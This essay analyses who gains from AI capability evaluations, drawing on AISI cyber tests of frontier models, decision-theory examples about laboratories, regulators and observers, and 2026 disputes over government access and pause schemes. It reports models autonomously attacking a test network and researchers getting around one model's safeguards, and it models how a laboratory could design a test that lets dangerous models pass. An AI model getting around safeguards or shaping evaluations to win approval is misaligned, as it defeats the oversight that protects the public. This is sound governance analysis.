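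Help Net Security reports that AISI also described the test network's main defences, the models' goal and how many tokens they used. The models received only the goal. AISI named the fields they drew on, including cryptography and the internal workings of operating systems. These details are far less useful to a criminal than a procedure that would work against a real company.

The public got the models in a different form from the one AISI had tested. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. According to Thesis9, only approved security users can have the version that refuses fewer cyber requests, and OpenAI still monitors how they use it.

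**Defenders** learned mainly how urgent the problem was. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British company networks without human help. He also expected models with similar abilities to become freely downloadable during 2027, which gives security teams a rough deadline. But he warned against treating the result as proof that AI could break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he admits that the only new thing about his advice to defenders is the urgency of following it.

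Defenders can also use such models. In an experiment that AISI described separately, a model found a way for an ordinary user of a computer system to reach other users' data. The tokens cost less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem, which involved five steps.

**Attackers** learned that a model could do this without a deliberately planted way in, and roughly what it cost. To use that knowledge, they would need a model without effective safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's point that they would also have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders. Criminals had already increased their use of AI before the report came out, so they probably learned little from the extra attention.

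**Rival developers** may have learned more. They now know that a general-purpose model can do original security research when given only a goal. They also know that OpenAI developed this ability within months, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. However, many could have learned some of this from OpenAI's own announcements and by trying the public models. AISI plans to test other companies' models on the same network, which would help defenders judge those models but could also produce another ranking.

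Publication can reduce the total harm and still leave some people worse off. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 2% chance of a serious break-in over the next six months, so about 20 will have one. A published warning persuades 200 of them to fix their weaknesses, which halves their risk. But it also encourages criminals, which raises everyone's risk by 5%, so the other 800 now face a 2.1% chance. The expected number of break-ins still falls from 20 to 18.9, and it would fall as long as publication raised the risk by less than about 11%.

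The other 800 organisations now have a 2.1% risk of a break-in instead of 2%. Some of them may be hospitals that can't afford to replace old systems. Someone who cares only about the total number of break-ins should support publication, but someone who cares only about those hospitals should oppose it unless the warning also brings the hospitals help.

### Telling some people first

In Theorem 2, the conflict arises because the AI gives everyone the same advice. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, as OpenAI does, so that defenders can get help that attackers can't. An evaluator can likewise share its transcripts with the people who will fix a weakness and publish only the headline result. AISI gave the prime minister its findings before publishing them, as reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but this alone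 did not protect any networks.

Vetting has its own problems. An attacker may pose as a security researcher, or behave well until he gets what he wants. A small charity with no security staff may never apply for access, even though it needs the help. If only the developer and a few officials have seen the evidence, outsiders can't check whether the headline finding is right.

An evaluator could also delay publication, giving the details to software makers and large networks first and publishing them once the weaknesses are fixed. But the time for this is limited, because criminals can run downloadable models without the original developer's safeguards. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at cyberattacks. By December 2026, Haigh put the gap at 4 to 6 months.

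## Is better information good for those who do not share the decision-maker's goals?

The hospitals that can't afford to replace their old systems are observers, affected by what institutes decide to publish and whom criminals decide to attack. Good's theorem doesn't cover observers. Even if everyone can expect to gain, by their own values, from what they learn before making a choice, it doesn't follow that they can expect to gain from what somebody else learns. That inference can fail even if the test is free, everyone knows its error rates, and no rival or criminal reacts to it.

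### Observers of the same test

Suppose an observer in the deployment example assigns a utility of −1,000 to deploying a dangerous model but agrees with the laboratory about everything else, including the 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Her expected utility is −192 if the laboratory deploys without a test, −12.8 if it deploys only if the model passes, and 0 if it holds back. The test is therefore good for her if the laboratory would otherwise have deployed the model, but bad for her if it would otherwise have held back.

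Without the test, a laboratory with *L* = 100 would not deploy. With it, the laboratory deploys the models that pass, which gains it 5.2 but lowers the observer's payoff from 0 to −12.8. A laboratory with *L* = 10 would deploy without the test, so the test changes its decision only for the models it flags, which the laboratory stops. That gains the laboratory only 1 but raises the observer's payoff from −192 to −12.8.

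Another observer might count a dangerous model as no loss (*L* = 0), perhaps because he earns money from every release and other people pay for the accidents. He gains when the test leads a cautious laboratory to deploy, but loses slightly when it leads a bolder one to hold back flagged models, because some of those are safe.

| Laboratory's *L* | What the test changes | Laboratory | Observer with *L* = 1,000 | Observer with *L* = 0 |
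|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Flagged models stay in the laboratory | 6 to 7 | −192 to −12.8 | 8 to 7.2 |
| 100 | Models that pass reach the public | 0 to 5.2 | 0 to −12.8 | 0 to 7.2 |
| 1,000 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An institute that wanted to protect people like the cautious observer would offer its tests first to developers who would otherwise release their models untested. Offering the same tests to a developer that was holding back for lack of evidence could harm the observer.

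### When everyone gains

Let *b* be the action the laboratory would take without the test, and *a*ᵣ the action it takes after result *r*. Let *V(a | r)* be an observer's expected utility from action *a*, given that result. The test then changes her expected utility by

Σ *p(r)* × [*V*(*a*ᵣ | *r*) − *V*(*b* | *r*)].

By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, none of these terms could be negative if the observer shared the laboratory's values, but some may be if her values differ. Everyone is sure to gain, or at least not to lose, if all agree that each change in the laboratory's decision is an improvement given the result that caused it. An observer can also gain even if she disagrees with some changes, as long as she likes the others more than she dislikes those.

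In the deployment example, the test changes what a given laboratory does after one result at most:

- If the laboratory would have held back, the change comes after a pass. It is worth 7.2 − 0.02*L* to an observer, using her own *L*, so she gains if her *L* is below 360.
- If the laboratory would have deployed, the change comes after a flag. It is worth 0.18*L* − 0.8 to her, so she gains if her *L* is above about 4.4.

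These are also the limits between which a person would act on the test if she were deciding. So if everyone's *L* lies between 4.4 and 360, everyone gains from the test, whichever of them decides. This range is wide enough to include someone with *L* = 5 and someone with *L* = 300, who would disagree sharply about releasing an untested model but would each be glad for the other to have the test.

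A more accurate test widens the range. If the test missed only 3.6% of dangerous models instead of 10%, the upper limit would rise from 360 to 1,000. A perfect test would be good for everyone who thinks safe models do some good and dangerous ones do some harm, whatever the amounts.

A more accurate test doesn't resolve disagreement about whether a safe model is good at all. Suppose a union official expects any deployed model, safe or not, to put her members out of work, and rates deployment at −5. With a perfect test, the laboratory with *L* = 100 would deploy 80% of the time instead of never, so she would lose 4. The laboratory with *L* = 10 would deploy 80% of the time instead of always, so she would gain 1. She benefits only if the test makes deployment less likely.

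The saboteur, who rates a dangerous deployment at +100 and a safe one at −10, has the opposite utilities from a laboratory with *L* = 100. When the laboratory is choosing, the test is worth 5.2 to it and −5.2 to her. For any decision-maker, there is a possible observer with the reverse utilities, so any test that benefits the decision-maker is bad under some set of values. Most people won't mind that a saboteur loses, but the cautious observer and the union official, whose concerns are ordinary, may lose too.

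### A test designed to persuade

So far, the test's designer has had no stake in the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies what happens when the person who designs a test wants a particular decision from the person who reads it. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both the prosecutor and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must by law report everything he finds.

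The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if there is a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The evidence incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, and the judge is willing to convict them all. She knows exactly what the prosecutor has done, and he has told no lies. But she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence.

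A laboratory that wants to deploy can do the same to a regulator. Suppose the regulator has *L* = 100. She approves a model only if its chance of being dangerous is at most 1 in 11, since that is where the expected benefit equals the expected harm. Without a test the chance is 20%, so she refuses. The laboratory designs its test as follows:

1. It makes sure that every safe model passes. These are 80% of all models.
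2. It lets some dangerous models pass too, until they make up 1 in 11 of the passes. That allows it to pass 40% of the dangerous models, or 8% of all models.
3. In total, 88% of models pass, and the regulator approves them.

| Test | Chance of approval | Regulator with *L* = 100 | Observer with *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Original test | 74% | 5.2 | −12.8 |
| Laboratory's test | 88% | 0 | −72 |
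| Perfect test | 80% | 8 | 8 |

Good's theorem still holds, because the regulator is no worse off than she was without a test. But the laboratory has taken all the benefit, and the cautious observer has fallen from 0 to −72. (The regulator is exactly undecided about a model that passes, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the designer wants. A real laboratory would let slightly fewer dangerous models through, to be sure of her approval.)

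A regulator with *L* = 10 would approve an untested model, so the laboratory would have no reason to offer her a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that bringing the two sides' goals closer can reduce how much they communicate. A stricter regulator gets better information. With a regulator at *L* = 1,000, the laboratory could let through only 4% of dangerous models. A member of the public with *L* = 100 would gain 7.2 from that arrangement, but nothing under a regulator who shared her values.

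The model shows that laboratories have an incentive to design tests this way, not that any of them has done so. It assumes that the laboratory can choose the test's error rates precisely, that the regulator knows them, and that the laboratory has no private knowledge of the AI model when it designs the test. Real error rates are seldom known so well. But the laboratory's ideal test, which never flags a safe model and misses many dangerous ones, looks much like a capability test run in good faith with weak tools or too little time. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory had stopped early because it ran out of ideas or because it liked the result. If the regulator also overestimated how many dangerous models the test catches, she would approve too many models and be worse off by her own standards too.

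### Disputes over access in 2026

Governments have wanted test results for themselves but have not always wanted others to have them. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary scheme, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

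Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

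The government's reasons are less certain than these events. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks that it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked. It also objected that the government had acted without a formal test or agreed threshold. An essay for the Harvard Law Review considers export-control law a strained basis for the order.

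Whatever the motive, the episode matches the table's first row. A finding about a model led a decision-maker to withdraw it. People who feared an attack had reason to be pleased, while customers who saw little danger lost a useful product for nearly three weeks.

Later that month, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open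 Questions*).

Britain had a direct interest in the answer. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says that Politico relied on a senior official and one other person, and that neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. But a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

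AISI's director had already told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, asked how long the arrangement would last, told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

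The senior American official said the White House made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* suggests that the White House may also have worried about foreign governments having powerful models that American officials had not assessed, but this is the outlet's guess. The official's reason is enough to explain the request. A government that wants to patch its own networks first can prefer that an ally learn about a weakness later, without wishing the ally any harm. Meanwhile, the ally's networks remain exposed, and its experts can't help look for weaknesses. So even countries with similar goals can disagree about who should learn something first.

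### Objections to the use and to the knowledge

Some critics of the American arrangements object to how the government may use its power over releases. Conner fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. These examples are hypothetical, and he accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, is on the other side of American politics from Conner's organisation but has much the same worry. It fears that officials who vet models before release could demand concessions from developers, and that such demands could come to restrict free speech.

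Both arguments concern what happens when knowledge of what a model can do comes with a power to block releases, and neither implies that the knowledge itself is bad. In the deployment example, suppose an observer thinks that giving the government this power does harm worth 20 to her, whatever the test shows. If the laboratory has *L* = 10 and she has *L* = 1,000, she should still accept the arrangement, because the test is worth 179.2 to her. If she also has *L* = 10, the test is worth only 1 to her and she should oppose the arrangement. People who agree about the danger of abuse and the test's accuracy can therefore still disagree about whether the government should run the test.

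A person could also object to the knowledge itself. Someone who believes that a model might be conscious could regard reading its activations as an intrusion, even if nobody ever acted on what they found. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that getting the information does no harm. She might think that a large enough benefit could justify the intrusion, or she might think it wrong however large the benefit. Amodei hopes that interpretability could help to establish whether AI systems have morally important experiences. If he is right, the research she objects to might be the best way to find out whether her objection is sound.

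### Who should design the test

Honest reporting doesn't solve the persuasion problem, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's model already assumes it. The regulator and the cautious observer would therefore be no better off if an independent body ran the laboratory's own test and certified the result, because the laboratory would still have designed the test. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that one organisation can create an evaluation and another can run it. A laboratory that properly ran a test designed by someone else could not choose its error rates.

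The American order partly does this by having the government develop its own measurements. Keeping them classified will also make it harder for developers to prepare their models for them. But the secrecy prevents observers from seeing how many dangerous models the government is willing to miss, so they can't tell whether its values are close to theirs. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models.

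An independent designer still has values, and they affect the test. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung applies the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that researchers have to judge which mistakes would do more harm, because their choice of method often makes one kind of mistake more likely and another less likely. Dung argues that this judgement is especially important in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals), because the chance of error is high and the results can quickly affect society. Words such as "harmless" also contain value judgements, which research papers often don't spell out.

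The choice of test can matter a great deal to an observer. The alternative test flags every dangerous model but also 40% of safe ones. A laboratory with *L* = 100 slightly prefers the original test, which is worth 5.2 to it, compared with 4.8 for the alternative. For the observer with *L* = 1,000, the original is worth −12.8 and the alternative 4.8. An independent designer who thought only about the laboratory's decision would pick the original, which leaves the laboratory 0.4 better off than the alternative would but the observer 17.6 worse off.

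Dung recommends that researchers state their values openly, invite criticism from the public and others outside the field, and give more influence to people without strong commercial interests. If the designer did state those values, the observer would still disagree with them, but she could see that the designer had chosen against her and could argue for the other test.

Independent designers also need models to test. The dispute over AISI showed that a developer can withhold a model and that a foreign government can ask it to. Testers who depend on voluntary access may therefore be reluctant to report findings that would annoy either of them.

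### Fixing the response in advance

Observers can also protect themselves by getting decision-makers to agree on a response before anyone runs the test. Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme of this kind for the developers of the most advanced models:

1. Developers or outside experts test each model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any that the public already uses, and stops publishing related research.
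3. Other developers receive notice and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could be purely voluntary, backed by public pressure. Developers could also sign an agreement, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or work under a law that requires them to test and pause. Whistleblowers or an auditor with access to documents and meetings could help enforce the scheme. Alaga and Schuett think the idea is promising but warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law. Having a third party pass on the notices might reduce this problem.

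A binding pause helps the cautious observer most when a developer would otherwise ignore a warning. A laboratory with *L* = 3 would deploy a model even if the test flagged it, leaving the observer with a value of −192. Forcing the laboratory to hold back flagged models would lower its own value by only 0.26 and raise hers to −12.8.

The scheme also makes rivals pause when a developer's model fails a test, so the developer loses less ground. If it had to stop alone, it would fall behind and might regret running the test. But a pause still sets a developer back, so developers who design their own tests have a strong reason to design ones that their models will pass. The scheme therefore works best when someone independent designs the tests, as in the version with a single auditor. The notices to rivals also create an idea hazard, which the ban on publishing related research wouldn't remove.

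In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that laboratories should run dangerous-capability evaluations, and 93% that laboratories should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. People with very different values of *L* could agree to that wording, and Alaga and Schuett don't define the threshold either. They want it to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but low enough to catch models that really are dangerous.

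Pausing after a failed test does not reduce the harm that can follow a pass, and that harm is why the cautious observer loses when the laboratory has *L* = 100. To reduce it, the decision-maker has to commit to a standard for approval. A regulator with *L* = 100 could announce, before the laboratory designs its test, that she will reject any test that lets through more than 4% of dangerous models. If such a test is possible, the laboratory will supply it, because its models would otherwise never get approval. She would then gain 7.2, and the observer with *L* = 1,000 would break even. But the laboratory has to believe her. If it offered a test that let through 30%, approving the models that passed would still be worth 2 to her, so she would be tempted to approve them anyway.

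Better evidence can sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose the laboratory with *L* = 100 agrees to deploy only models that pass both the original test and the interpretability tool whose mistakes are independent of the test's. The laboratory then gains 6.08 and the observer 2.48, so both prefer this to having no tests. If no such tool exists, either the laboratory forgoes 5.2 by not deploying or the observer loses 12.8 when it deploys. These figures don't show that the observer loses more, because each party's utilities are on its own scale and expected utility theory provides no way to convert one into the other.
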